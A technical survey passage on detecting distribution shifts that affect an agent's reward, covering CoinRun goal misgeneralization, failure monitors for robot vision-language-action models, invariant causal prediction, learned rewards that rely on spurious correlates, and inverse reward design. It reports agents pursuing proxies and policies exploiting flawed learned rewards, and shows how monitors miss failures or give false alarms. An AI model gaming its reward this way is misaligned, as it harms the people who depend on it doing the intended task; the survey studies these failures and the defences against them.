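The helper with raw images asked only when a coin was present. The helper with latent features seemed to ignore the coin and asked near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether to jump and how far. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the latent features don't capture whether a coin is present, which would explain why detectors based on the agent's internal state didn't react to it. They attribute this to training that captures only what is immediately relevant to reward.

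### Does the agent represent the coin?

The experiment shows that one helper didn't make obvious use of the coin, but the features may still contain some trace of it. Asking at ledges worked well enough to beat the expert, so the helper had little need to find the coin even if the features recorded it faintly. The ledge explanation also doesn't explain why this helper made fewer than half as many requests when the coin was present. Trinh and colleagues note that the coin was often on a ledge, which on its own would suggest more requests.

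A more direct test would be to train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the latent features whether a coin is in view. Trinh and colleagues did not report such a test. They also used only the second-to-last layer, and an earlier layer might well encode whether a coin is present.

Other work on the same kind of agent gives mixed evidence on whether the coin affects it. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the critic's estimate rose sharply near the end of the level, but a visible coin made no discernible difference. However, their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similarly small gap, with a standard agent getting the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The coin may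 therefore slightly influence what the agent does.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) gives a stronger reason for caution. It studies an agent that learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze and often goes to that corner even when the cheese is elsewhere. Several channels in its network still track the cheese's location, so an agent can represent an object and fail to pursue it. The maze agent had more need to track its target than the coin agent did, because during training the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five region in the corner, while the coin was always next to the wall. It would be unsurprising if the coin agent's network did not track the coin, but only a probe could settle this.

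CoinRun is also an indirect test of omitted features. Its reward depends on the coin at every success, and if training can lose that feature, it can more easily lose one that never affects the reward. But the wall was a perfect substitute for the coin, and an omitted feature can be lost without a substitute, so the rate of loss in one case is weak evidence about the rate in the other.

### A follow-up in 19 environments

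*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to a benchmark called YRC-Bench ("yield and request control"). It reports results for 19 environments: three grid worlds, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent trains on one version of each environment and then has to cope with a harder or altered one, where it can call on an expert but incurs a penalty for doing so.

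Setting the detectors' thresholds is difficult because the agent has no access to the expert during training. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulated the situation on the training tasks, using a weakened copy of the agent as the novice and the agent itself as the expert. Random requests again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments.

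They also trained helpers directly on the test environments. In 15 of the 19, helpers that received the raw observations did better than those that received only the agent's latent features or action probabilities. The advantage was smaller in the grid worlds, where observations are simple and the agent's features contain most of the relevant information. By the data-processing inequality, an ideal helper would never do worse with the observations than with features computed from them. Real helpers have limited training, so useful features can still make learning easier.

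In CoinRun, however, detectors that had seen only the training levels did better with latent features than with raw images. A helper trained on the changed environment can learn which image details matter, but a detector without that experience has to treat them all alike, so it may do better with features that hold less information.

YRC-Bench's version of CoinRun moves from easy levels to hard ones rather than misplacing the coin, so it tests the agent's skill more than its goal. This may be one reason why detectors based on the agent's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, since an agent facing a harder jump is likely to be unsure of its next action. There is also some doubt about the Deep SVDD results. In the main text, the agent calls the expert when an input lies far from the training data, but in the appendix it calls the expert when the anomaly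 score is low, which is backwards. The comparison stands if this is only an error in the description, but if the code followed the appendix, the agent would have called the expert in the most familiar situations.

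## Detecting only the changes that affect task performance

Detectors built on task-trained features use those features as a proxy for relevance. A more direct approach is to raise an alarm only when a change makes the agent worse at its task. New wallpaper then causes no alarm as long as the robot works as well as before.

### Testing a performance guarantee

Farid, Veer and colleagues describe a way to detect only the changes that affect a robot's task performance in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*. The designer defines a cost, from 0 to 1, that measures how badly a run went, trains the robot on a sample of environments, and computes an upper limit on its average cost across all environments from the same source. If the costs in new environments clearly exceed the limit, those environments probably come from a different, harder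 source.

The limit has to allow for luck, because a policy may do better on its training sample than it would in general. For this, Farid and colleagues use a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes. Before seeing the data, the designer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies. Training turns it into a new distribution P, and the designer draws the robot's policy from P. With m training environments, the policy's average cost in general is at most C̄, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

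C̄ = average cost in training + √R

R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / 2m

D₂ measures how far training moved the distribution. The allowance for luck increases with how much the training data shaped the policy and decreases with sample size. With 10,000 environments and δ at 0.01, the allowance is at least 0.03. Training minimizes C̄ as a whole, so it favors policies with a strong guarantee as well as a low training cost.

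The robot then runs in n new environments and records its average cost, C′. If those environments were no harder than the training ones, the probability of an average at least this far above the limit would be no more than

exp(−2n(C′ − C̄)²)

The test raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 0.05. Suppose the limit on average cost is 0.1 and each failed grasp costs 1. Three failures in four attempts give a p-value of 0.034, which triggers the alarm, while one failure in four gives 0.84, which doesn't. A second version of the test estimates the difference in cost between the new and old environments. It can also classify the new environments as no harder than the old ones, or return "unknown" when there is too little evidence.

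In the first experiment, a robot arm learned to pick up 500 simulated mugs, with a limit of 0.1. (The formula above can't give a limit below 0.14 for 500 mugs, so the 0.1 presumably comes from a tighter version.) When bowls replaced the mugs, the alarm sounded after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. It did not sound for new mugs in familiar positions.

In the second experiment, a drone flew between obstacles using depth images, and its cost rose as it came closer to an obstacle. In one test, four obstacles were placed randomly, a change from training that left the average cost almost the same. Two detectors that use the policy's outputs, maximum softmax probability and Max-Logit, flagged 100% and 98.6% of the batches of ten environments, while the new detectors flagged 0.1%. On a real drone, the new detectors also flagged wind of about 5 m/s from a fan at its highest setting.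 Wind doesn't appear in a depth image, so a detector that used only the image or the policy's output would have missed it.

This method needs a lot of evidence. Ten flights were not enough to trigger an alarm when the gaps between the real obstacles were narrowed. In simulation, the two older detectors flagged slightly harder environments more often than the new detectors did. The guarantee applies only to a batch of fixed size, so a robot that repeated the test after every run would raise false alarms at a higher rate than the chosen level.

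A more serious drawback is that the robot has to finish its runs, and perhaps crash, before the detector has any costs to use. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead.

### Predicting the consequences of an unfamiliar image

*Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) describes an older method that already worked from predictions. A network for a small robot car predicts the time to a collision from a camera image and a planned series of steering commands. Its predictions are unreliable for images unlike those in training, so the method first translates each new image into several familiar ones.

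The translation uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then redraws it. The compression is uncertain, so the method samples several lists and redraws an image from each. The autoencoder has only learned to draw scenes from training, so the new images look familiar. The collision predictor then evaluates all of them, and the car asks for help when

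μ − βσ < 2 seconds

where μ is the average predicted time to collision, σ is the spread of the predictions, and β sets how cautious the car is.

Suppose the walls are an unfamiliar color. One redrawn image may have white walls and another gray, but the walls are in the same place in both, so the predictions agree. A traffic cone absent from training may become a familiar obstacle in one image and empty floor in another. If the predicted times are 1.5 and 6 seconds, μ is 3.75 and σ is 2.25. With β at 1, the car requests help.

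McAllister and colleagues trained the predictor on a real car in one building and tested it on recordings from another. They assumed that whenever the car asked for help, a person would prevent any crash. The table shows the share of crashes averted when the car drove itself 50% or 90% of the time.

| Method | 50% autonomous | 90% autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Image likelihood alone | 23.6% | 7.6% |
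| Ensemble of collision predictors | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble with translated images | 91.4% | 64.0% |

Requesting help at random half the time would avert roughly half of the car's crashes, and image likelihood did worse than that. Most of the improvement came from predicting collisions. Translation added little to the ensemble but helped weaker predictors more, raising one of them from 82.0% to 88.9% at the lower level of autonomy.

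Translation can also erase an omitted feature. McAllister and colleagues expect the autoencoder to drop whatever varied little in training and fill in typical values. If the delivery robot had a thermal camera, the autoencoder would probably redraw dangerously hot ground as ordinary ground, because its training images contained no other kind. Even if the image kept the heat, a collision predictor would not have been trained to react to it.

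### Tests for harmful covariate shift

Detectron, which Ginsberg and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for covariate shifts that make a classifier's answers unreliable, without needing labels for the new data. Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) explain in *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* that it trains copies of the classifier to agree with the original on familiar data but disagree with it on a sample of new data. The copies can't easily do both if the new sample resembles the familiar data. When they succeed, the training data did not settle what the answers should be on the new sample. Saragih and colleagues note that Detectron performs best relative to other methods on samples of fewer than 100.

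In principle, this approach suits failures like the one in CoinRun, where the coin was always beside the wall in training. A reward model that rewards reaching the wall and one that rewards reaching the coin agree on every training level but disagree once the coin is moved. However, a flexible network may also learn to reverse its predictions on dark images, even if the original classifier works well at dusk. Disagreement shows only that other predictions would have fitted the training data, not that the original ones are wrong.

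### Failure monitors for robots that follow instructions

Much recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. These models often cope with unfamiliar scenes, so novelty is a poor guide to whether they will fail. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested one such model, OpenVLA, in 1,400 simulated runs with altered backgrounds, cameras, lighting, image noise, instructions, object layouts or robot starting positions. OpenVLA succeeded in 751 runs, and its failure rate ranged from 27.5% for altered layouts to 77.5% for altered cameras.

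VLA-Scope first classifies the scene from the opening image and instruction. It detected altered scenes with an AUROC of 0.945 and identified the kind of change 91% of the time. Yet the identified kind of change alone predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.674. A second classifier therefore adds the robot's movements so far and the model's internal features, averaged over the run. On tasks it had not trained on, its AUROC for predicting failure was 0.685 after 10 actions and 0.850 after 60.

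Better predictions therefore meant later warnings, and false alarms were still common. Within 60 actions, the estimated risk had crossed 50% at least once in 84% of the runs that failed and 51% of those that succeeded. The complete system also estimates risk only for scenes it first classifies as altered, so it would have given no estimate for 45 of the 649 failures.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measure how much a robot's actions change when the model's weights change slightly. They make four copies of the model and add small random changes to each copy's weights. The score is the variance of the movements that the original and the copies output, averaged over the planned steps and over recent decisions. If training included many situations similar to the current one, the changes to the weights should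 make little difference.

A simpler alternative, action sampling, keeps the weights fixed and varies the random noise from which the model generates its actions. The sampled actions may differ only because there are several good ways to do a task, such as picking up a cup. Lee and Har compared the two methods, along with three others, on 6,000 runs from the LIBERO-PRO test suites, which alter familiar simulated tasks. They scored each method by AUROC, with failed runs as the positives.

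| Method | Average AUROC | Range over 12 suites |
|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation | 0.866 | 0.640–0.961 |
| Entropy of sampled movements | 0.843 | 0.428–0.951 |
| Action sampling | 0.814 | 0.484–0.948 |
| Random network distillation (features) | 0.736 | 0.542–0.968 |
| Distance to familiar clusters (features) | 0.625 | 0.362–0.948 |

The last two methods measure novelty in the model's internal features, and their results are erratic. Lee and Har say this is because successful runs can also look novel. In one suite, 97.8% of runs succeeded despite altered objects.

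Measuring novelty in features can still work. In a test on a real robot arm, Lee and Har replaced a green cup with a black one. Random network distillation, which scores how badly one network predicts another's output on the new features, had an AUROC of 0.948, against 0.862 for weight perturbation. They suggest that novelty tracks failure more closely when the robot has only one task. The test had only 50 runs, so the difference could also be partly luck.

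### Why an accurate monitor can give too many warnings

A monitor can have a high AUROC even when most of its warnings are false. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its successes from 57 to 17 in 100 runs. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of one layer to recognize the last 20 steps before a failure, and tested how well it picked out the last 15. Within the failed runs, its AUROC was 0.972. A score based on how much a slight shift of the image changed the actions was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.496.

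The classifier's AUPRC was only 0.352. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision (the share of warnings that are correct) over levels of recall (the share of positives caught). A random monitor's AUPRC equals the share of steps that are positive, not 0.5.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 steps come just before a failure, and the monitor flags 27 of them along with 5% of the other 970. That makes about 49 false alarms, so only 27 of the 76 warnings, or 36%, are correct. The monitor can still have a high AUROC, because AUROC depends on the false-alarm rate and not on the share of warnings that are correct. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, that share falls as dangerous steps become rarer.

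With unaltered images, the monitor gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA often failed even with a clear view. The AUROC of 0.972 is also probably higher than it would be in new situations, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. They couldn't measure the AUROC for altered colors, because the robot never failed in 100 such runs. That is odd, given that it failed in 43 of 100 runs with the original colors.

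### Training monitors for unfamiliar conditions

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare a monitor for changes that may occur later. They start from SAFE, which predicts failure from a robot model's internal features. They then run the robot with distractor objects, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions, and use these extra runs to train the monitor and set its threshold. In simulation, they choose distractors that do not change the task, so the extra runs contain examples of harmless novelty as well as failures.

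The results are F1 scores averaged over nine alarm settings. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Robot model and setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| π₀, real arm | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.541 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every case, but with π₀ on the real arm, both did worse than an alarm that sounded on every run. Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that the monitor may still fail on changes unlike those in the data they collected, and that collecting this data takes extra robot time.

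An alarm is also of little use after the cup has broken. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, argue that a monitor should learn from the steps before a mistake, because the later ones only show what a failed run looks like. They trained their monitor, VLA-TuG, this way and measured the share of failures it caught no later than the mistake itself, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 40%. An alarm unrelated to the outcome would score about 20% at most.

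On familiar tasks, VLA-TuG scored 67.8%, slightly below the 71.2% scored by a version of Mahalanobis distance that compares how close a step is to failed and to successful training runs. On skills absent from training, VLA-TuG fell to 39.0% and Mahalanobis distance to 15.9%. Learning from the steps before a mistake seems to help most when the task is new, but VLA-TuG still missed most failures on these skills or caught them too late.

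Podolinsky and colleagues also tried to set VLA-TuG's threshold to meet limits on both false alarms and missed or late detections. Of the 14 experiments, each with different tasks held out, between 4 and 7 had no threshold that could meet both limits, depending on how strict the limits were. In the rest, both limits held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in only 40% to 86% of cases, because the statistical guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the runs used to set the threshold.

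### A robot can succeed while doing damage

All of these detectors depend on how someone defines a bad outcome. In VLA-Scope, a run is a success if the simulator reports that the robot finished the task within 220 actions. In the grasping experiment, the cost is zero if the arm lifts the mug by 10 cm without its palm touching the mug. An arm that did this while knocking another mug off the table would also have a cost of zero.

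Suppose the delivery robot moves to a district full of hot asphalt, and its cost measures only delay and damage to grass. The robot can travel quickly on asphalt and has no grass to damage there, so its average cost may be lower than in training, even as the heat ruins its battery. The performance test would raise no alarm. With enough runs, the version that compares costs directly would classify the district as no harder than the training environments.

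Training a monitor on success labels can make this worse. If the robot delivers its parcel but damages its battery, the run is still labeled a success, which trains the monitor to treat any sign of heat in that run as safe. Weight perturbation doesn't use labels to compute its score, but its perturbed copies are unlikely to disagree about how to cross a bare path.

Optimization can also increase the designed reward by sacrificing features that the reward omits, as on the recommendation website. A detector that responded only to drops in the designed reward would never have raised an alarm there.

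### Widening the definition of success

One reply is that designers can widen the definition of success. The rule about the gripper's palm already does this, since the arm can lift a mug and still break the rule. A reviewer could also watch recordings and report anything that went wrong, including kinds of damage that nobody listed beforehand. Recognizing a broken vase takes much less foresight than setting a penalty for it in advance.

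Such reviews may be cheap. Podolinsky and colleagues had Google's Gemini model watch their recordings, mark when each failure began and assign it to one of ten types. This cost about one cent per failed run, and less than $50 for all the labels on 3,180 runs. To find hidden damage, a reviewer would have to check successful runs just as carefully. At a similar price per run, reviewing a million deliveries would cost about $10,000.

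The harder problem is that a reviewer can judge only what the recording shows. Ordinary video does not show how hot the ground is, and a battery that ages too quickly may not fail for months. A designer would have to add a temperature sensor or track battery life, which again requires suspecting that heat matters.

Rare damage also takes a long time to detect from outcomes alone. Suppose the cost is widened to include damage, and the average cost in the new district is 0.05 above the guaranteed limit. The formula for the performance test gives about 600 runs before an alarm at the 0.05 significance level. Since no run can cost more than 1, at least 30 of them would have gone badly by then. A monitor that predicts damage could warn sooner, but it would need recorded examples of the damage.

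## Causes of reward and features that merely accompany it

In training, the wall at the end of a CoinRun level predicted the reward as well as the coin did, but only the coin caused it. A designer who knew which features cause the reward could build a detector on those alone. Statisticians have a method for distinguishing causes from features that merely accompany the reward, and researchers have adapted it to reinforcement learning.

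### Parents, ancestors and correlates

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Suppose a city waters its lawns, which keeps them green and also leaves the ground damp. The delivery robot's designed reward depends only on greenness:

watering → greenness → designed reward

watering → dampness

Greenness is a parent of the reward because it influences the reward directly. Watering is an ancestor because it influences the reward through greenness. Parents also count as ancestors. Dampness is a spurious correlate. Damp ground usually has a low reward because watering makes ground both damp and green, but hosing down a bare path would leave its reward unchanged.

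A designer can read the parents of a handwritten reward from its formula, but a reward computed by a neural network has no readable formula. Even a readable formula doesn't show the reward's other ancestors, because those depend on how the world works.

### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) presents a method for finding a target's causes by comparing data from several environments. The relation between a target and all its direct causes stays the same when other variables change, but the relation between the target and a mere correlate may change.

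In the linear version, the target Y must satisfy the same equation in every environment:

Y = μ + γ·X + ε

Here X is the list of features, and the weights γ are nonzero only for features in some subset S. The random error ε is independent of the features in S and has the same distribution in every environment. The method, called invariant causal prediction, tests whether each possible subset could satisfy this equation and keeps only the features that appear in every subset that passes.

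Suppose the robot collects data in two districts. The reward is minus greenness plus a small random error, and dampness is greenness plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Greenness has a variance of 1 in district A and 4 in district B, which has more lawns.

| Features in the subset | Best prediction in A | Best prediction in B | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Constant, error variance about 1 | Constant, error variance about 4 | No |
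| Dampness | −0.5 × dampness | −0.8 × dampness | No |
| Greenness | −1 × greenness | −1 × greenness | Yes |
| Greenness, dampness | −1 × greenness | −1 × greenness | Yes |

Greenness is the only feature in both passing subsets, so the method returns greenness.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset with probability at most α, the method returns only true causes with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the true set of causes passes its test with at least that probability, and when it passes, every feature common to all passing subsets is a true cause. The guarantee assumes that the environments do not change how the target responds to its causes, and the basic version also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the target and its causes. The number of subsets doubles with each feature, so 20 features require about a million tests.

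### Why future reward requires ancestors

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to agents. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent's task. The tasks in the paper's family of block MDPs share underlying states, dynamics and rewards but differ in what the agent observes, as when a room gets new wallpaper. Each observation still determines the underlying state.

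Their Theorem 1 shows that a representation that keeps all the ancestors of the reward and nothing else is a bisimulation across every environment in the family. In each environment, two observations that agree on these variables give the same reward for any action and the same probabilities for the ancestors' next values. The proof uses the fact that every parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor, so no variable outside the set can influence one inside it. The theorem assumes that variables influence one another only from one time step to the next, and that the environments differ only in variables outside the set.

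The variables that directly determine reward, its causal parents, are not enough to predict future reward. In CartPole, the reward depends on the cart's position and the pole's angle. Two poles at the same angle earn the same reward now, but one may be falling while the other swings upright, so predicting future reward also requires the velocities. A detector that measured only position and angle would miss a hard push until the pole had moved.

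Zhang and colleagues find the ancestors by running invariant causal prediction with the reward as the target, then with each feature it returns as the target, until no new features appear. They tested this on a system with three variables, in which the third did not affect the future values of the other two. After training in three environments, the method discarded the third variable, and its predictions had no error when that variable took new values. The errors of a model that used all three variables grew without limit as the third moved further from its training values.

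For images, the method trains an encoder to predict rewards and future observations, and a second network to identify from the encoder's features which environment each image came from. Training penalizes the encoder when the second network is accurate. With a simulated running cheetah and two background colors in training, the encoder predicted better on new backgrounds than a model trained on the pooled data. With only one training background, it could not separate the cheetah's movements from the background. In another test, an agent that had to swing up a pole received an extra input equal to one of the true state variables multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in the test. The method considerably reduced the drop in performance caused by this change.

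These experiments measured prediction and control, not novelty detection. A detector built on such an encoder would probably ignore new backgrounds, but the penalty also pushes the encoder to discard anything else that identifies the environment. If one of the robot's training districts is hotter than the others, heat identifies it, and the encoder will tend to discard information about heat unless it helps to predict the reward or the other features the encoder keeps.

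### What an alarm should mean

The right response to an alarm depends on the causal role of the feature that left its training range. In the bed of lettuce, that feature is greenness, a direct cause of the designed reward, so the alarm should lead the robot to find out how bad it would be to cross the lettuce.

Suppose a burst pipe soaks a bare path, and wet paths are harmless. If the designed reward depends only on greenness, the path gets the same reward as before, which is what the designer wants, so the robot should carry on without raising an alarm.

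The same burst pipe is a problem if a network learned the reward from ground where greenness, g, and dampness, w, almost always moved together. The network might have split the weight between them:

learned reward = −0.5g − 0.5w

A typical bare path has both features at −1 and a typical lawn has both at 1, so the learned reward is correctly 1 for the path and −1 for the lawn. When the pipe raises the path's dampness to 3, the path's reward falls to −1, and the robot no longer has a reason to prefer the path to the lawn. Like the green paint, the water causes a reward-relevant shift even though nothing the designer cares about has changed, so the robot should sound an alarm and the designer should correct the reward.

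A detector that measured only the learned reward's output would miss this, because −1 is an ordinary value. One that measured only the true causes of the intended reward would also miss it, because greenness has not changed. Mahalanobis distance on greenness and dampness would catch it. If the two features had a correlation of 0.99 in training, the soaked path scores about 801, far above the two-feature cut-off of 7.38. But the score is the same whether or not the reward depends on dampness, so this detector would also raise the alarm when the change in dampness is harmless. To distinguish the two cases, a detector needs information about which features the designed reward actually uses, as well as which ones it should use.

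### Learned rewards that rely on correlates

Designers often learn a reward by asking people to compare pairs of behaviors. The usual model takes the probability that a person prefers behavior B to behavior A to be

exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the total reward of each behavior, and training adjusts r to fit the choices. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied how such rewards go wrong. Causal confusion means relying on features that correlate with the target without causing it, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it happens in reward learning.

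Tien and colleagues generated the choices from a known true reward, so they could check the learned reward against it. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for three simulated robot tasks, then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward |
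|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave failing policies higher totals than successful ones, so the problem was in the rewards rather than the policy training. In the reaching task, high joint speeds correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, and the policy spun the arm much faster than in any of the comparisons. Removing joint speeds and other irrelevant inputs from the reward model greatly improved the policy.

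In the feeding task, removing irrelevant inputs did not help because the reward model's error involved a feature that does cause reward, the distance between spoon and mouth. In nearly all the training data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward a lower signed distance instead of a lower absolute distance. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Having the right features does not guarantee a good reward, though a detector that uses those features could still flag a spoon in such an unusual place.

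Tien and colleagues also tested a reward model that could not observe the food, which makes food an omitted feature. The policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model observed everything. Without the food data, the reward model gave more weight to irrelevant joint angles and movements. The estimated KL divergence between the policy's behavior and the reward model's training data rose from 4.7 to 45.7. An omitted feature might therefore be detectable indirectly, if omitting it leads the agent into behavior that looks novel in other features. But this is only one task, and the recommendation website shows that an agent can sacrifice an omitted feature with little change in the others. When Tien and colleagues penalized the agent for leaving the training distribution, performance got worse.

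Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give a clear example of a learned reward that follows a correlate rather than the cause. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. In training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling tasks and always blue for pushing and placing tasks. The researchers then swapped the colors and measured how often the learned reward, which took images as input, scored the right behavior higher.

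| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| All four tasks together | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| All four tasks, with reasons | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

On the pulling task, the separately trained reward was right in every comparison before the swap and in almost none after it. Training on all four tasks helped because color had opposite relations to reward in different tasks. In invariant causal prediction, a correlate's relation to the target similarly changes between environments.

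The biggest improvement came from adding a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space of features, and training adjusts the reward so that differences along that direction account for the choice. With measurements instead of images as input, giving reasons for only a quarter of the choices raised accuracy on picking from 54.0% to 78.3%. Hwang and colleagues generated the reasons automatically but warn that real ones may be noisy or expensive to collect.

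### Causal rubrics for language models

Reward models for language models similarly learn to favor long or neatly formatted answers, which people often prefer for other reasons. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, a method intended to break these correlations. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

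These rewrites also change features that only correlate with quality, since a clearer answer may be longer. Crome therefore matches pairs of answers with unrelated questions and labels each pair a tie. For example, two answers about volcanoes are equally unhelpful to someone who asked about taxes. These ties teach the reward model not to prefer an answer for its length or style, without anyone having to list the spurious attributes.

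The table shows how often reward models based on Gemma-2-9B picked the better of two answers on RewardBench, a standard test. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| Reward model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

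Crome also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration that keep an answer's meaning, such as paraphrases and added punctuation. However, its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to its RewardBench score, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome was therefore only slightly less sensitive to the alterations, and most of its lead on altered answers comes from its higher accuracy on the original ones.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests reward models on rewrites that shorten an answer without changing its content. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also aims to reduce reward models' reliance on length and style.

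Crome needs a list of causes, and the language model can supply one because people have written a lot about what makes an answer good. A language model might also suggest that hot ground is bad for batteries. But if the list omits an attribute that matters, the added comparisons don't teach the reward model about that attribute, and the tie labels may teach the reward model to ignore it.

### What the training data can't settle

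With only one training environment, invariant causal prediction selects no features. Every subset of features passes the invariance test because there is no second environment to compare against. This includes the empty subset, so no feature appears in every passing subset.

Adding environments doesn't help with a feature that never varies. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a variable that stays constant throughout training. A representation that includes it fits the data as well as one that leaves it out, but the two can behave differently once the variable changes. Similarly, if the ground never got dangerously hot in training, the training data can't establish the effect of dangerous heat.

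In *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) treat each policy the agent follows as a separate environment, which gives them several environments from one task. This can help with features that the agent's actions affect. But a robot in a town without hot asphalt won't encounter it under any policy.

The guarantee of Peters and colleagues also guards against the wrong error for a detector. It limits the chance of including a feature that isn't a cause, but the method may miss any number of real causes. That suits a scientist who wants to avoid false claims, but a detector would fail to monitor every cause the method missed. A designer could instead use the confidence intervals that the method gives for each weight, and drop a feature only if its interval is narrow and close to zero. Heat that never varied would then stay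 in the detector, because the data put no limit on its weight. Either way, analysts can rarely validate a causal finding with the data at hand, so they can't be sure whether to trust it, as *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) points out.

Even with ideal data, these methods find only the causes of the reward the designer gives them. They would leave out heat if the target were the designed reward, even if the robot gathered data in many districts, including very hot ones. If the target were people's judgments of each trip, they could identify heat as a cause from the same data, provided that the people knew what had happened to the battery. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the target. Dampness is spurious for the designed reward, but it would be a cause of the intended reward if wet paths made the robot skid into pedestrians.

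## Inverse reward design as a test for reward-relevant novelty

The causal methods take the designed reward as their target, so they can't find anything it leaves out. Inverse reward design treats the designed reward as evidence about the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer chooses a reward because it makes the agent behave well in the training environment. Several intended rewards could explain the same choice, and the agent keeps them all as candidates. If an unfamiliar situation scores differently under these candidates, the agent has a reason to doubt its reward. If the scores match, the agent can carry on, however far the situation is from the training data.

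### From the designed reward to the intended one

The reward for a route is a weighted sum of the route's features. Let w̃ be the designed weights and w* the intended ones, and let φ̃ be the average features of the agent's behavior when it optimizes w̃ in the training environment. The probability that the designer picks w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

The product w*·φ̃ is the true value of the resulting behavior to the designer. The constant β sets how skilled the designer is. When β is 0, the designer picks a reward at random, and when β is high, the designer almost always picks a reward that produces the best possible behavior.

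Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the intended reward:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) · exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the candidate's probability before anyone sees the designed reward. Z(w*) adds up the exponential for every reward the designer could have picked, and each term requires computing how the agent would behave under that reward. This is usually too much computation, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of rewards. The other treats the behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it β times and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior.

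Suppose the delivery robot's training map has a 4-step route that crosses 2 squares of lawn and an 8-step route on bare paths. Each step subtracts 1 point. The intended weight on a lawn square is either 0 or −5, and the intended weight on a dangerously hot square is −5, 0 or 5, with all combinations equally likely at first. The designer hasn't thought about heat and picks −5 for lawn and 0 for heat, so the robot takes the 8-step route.

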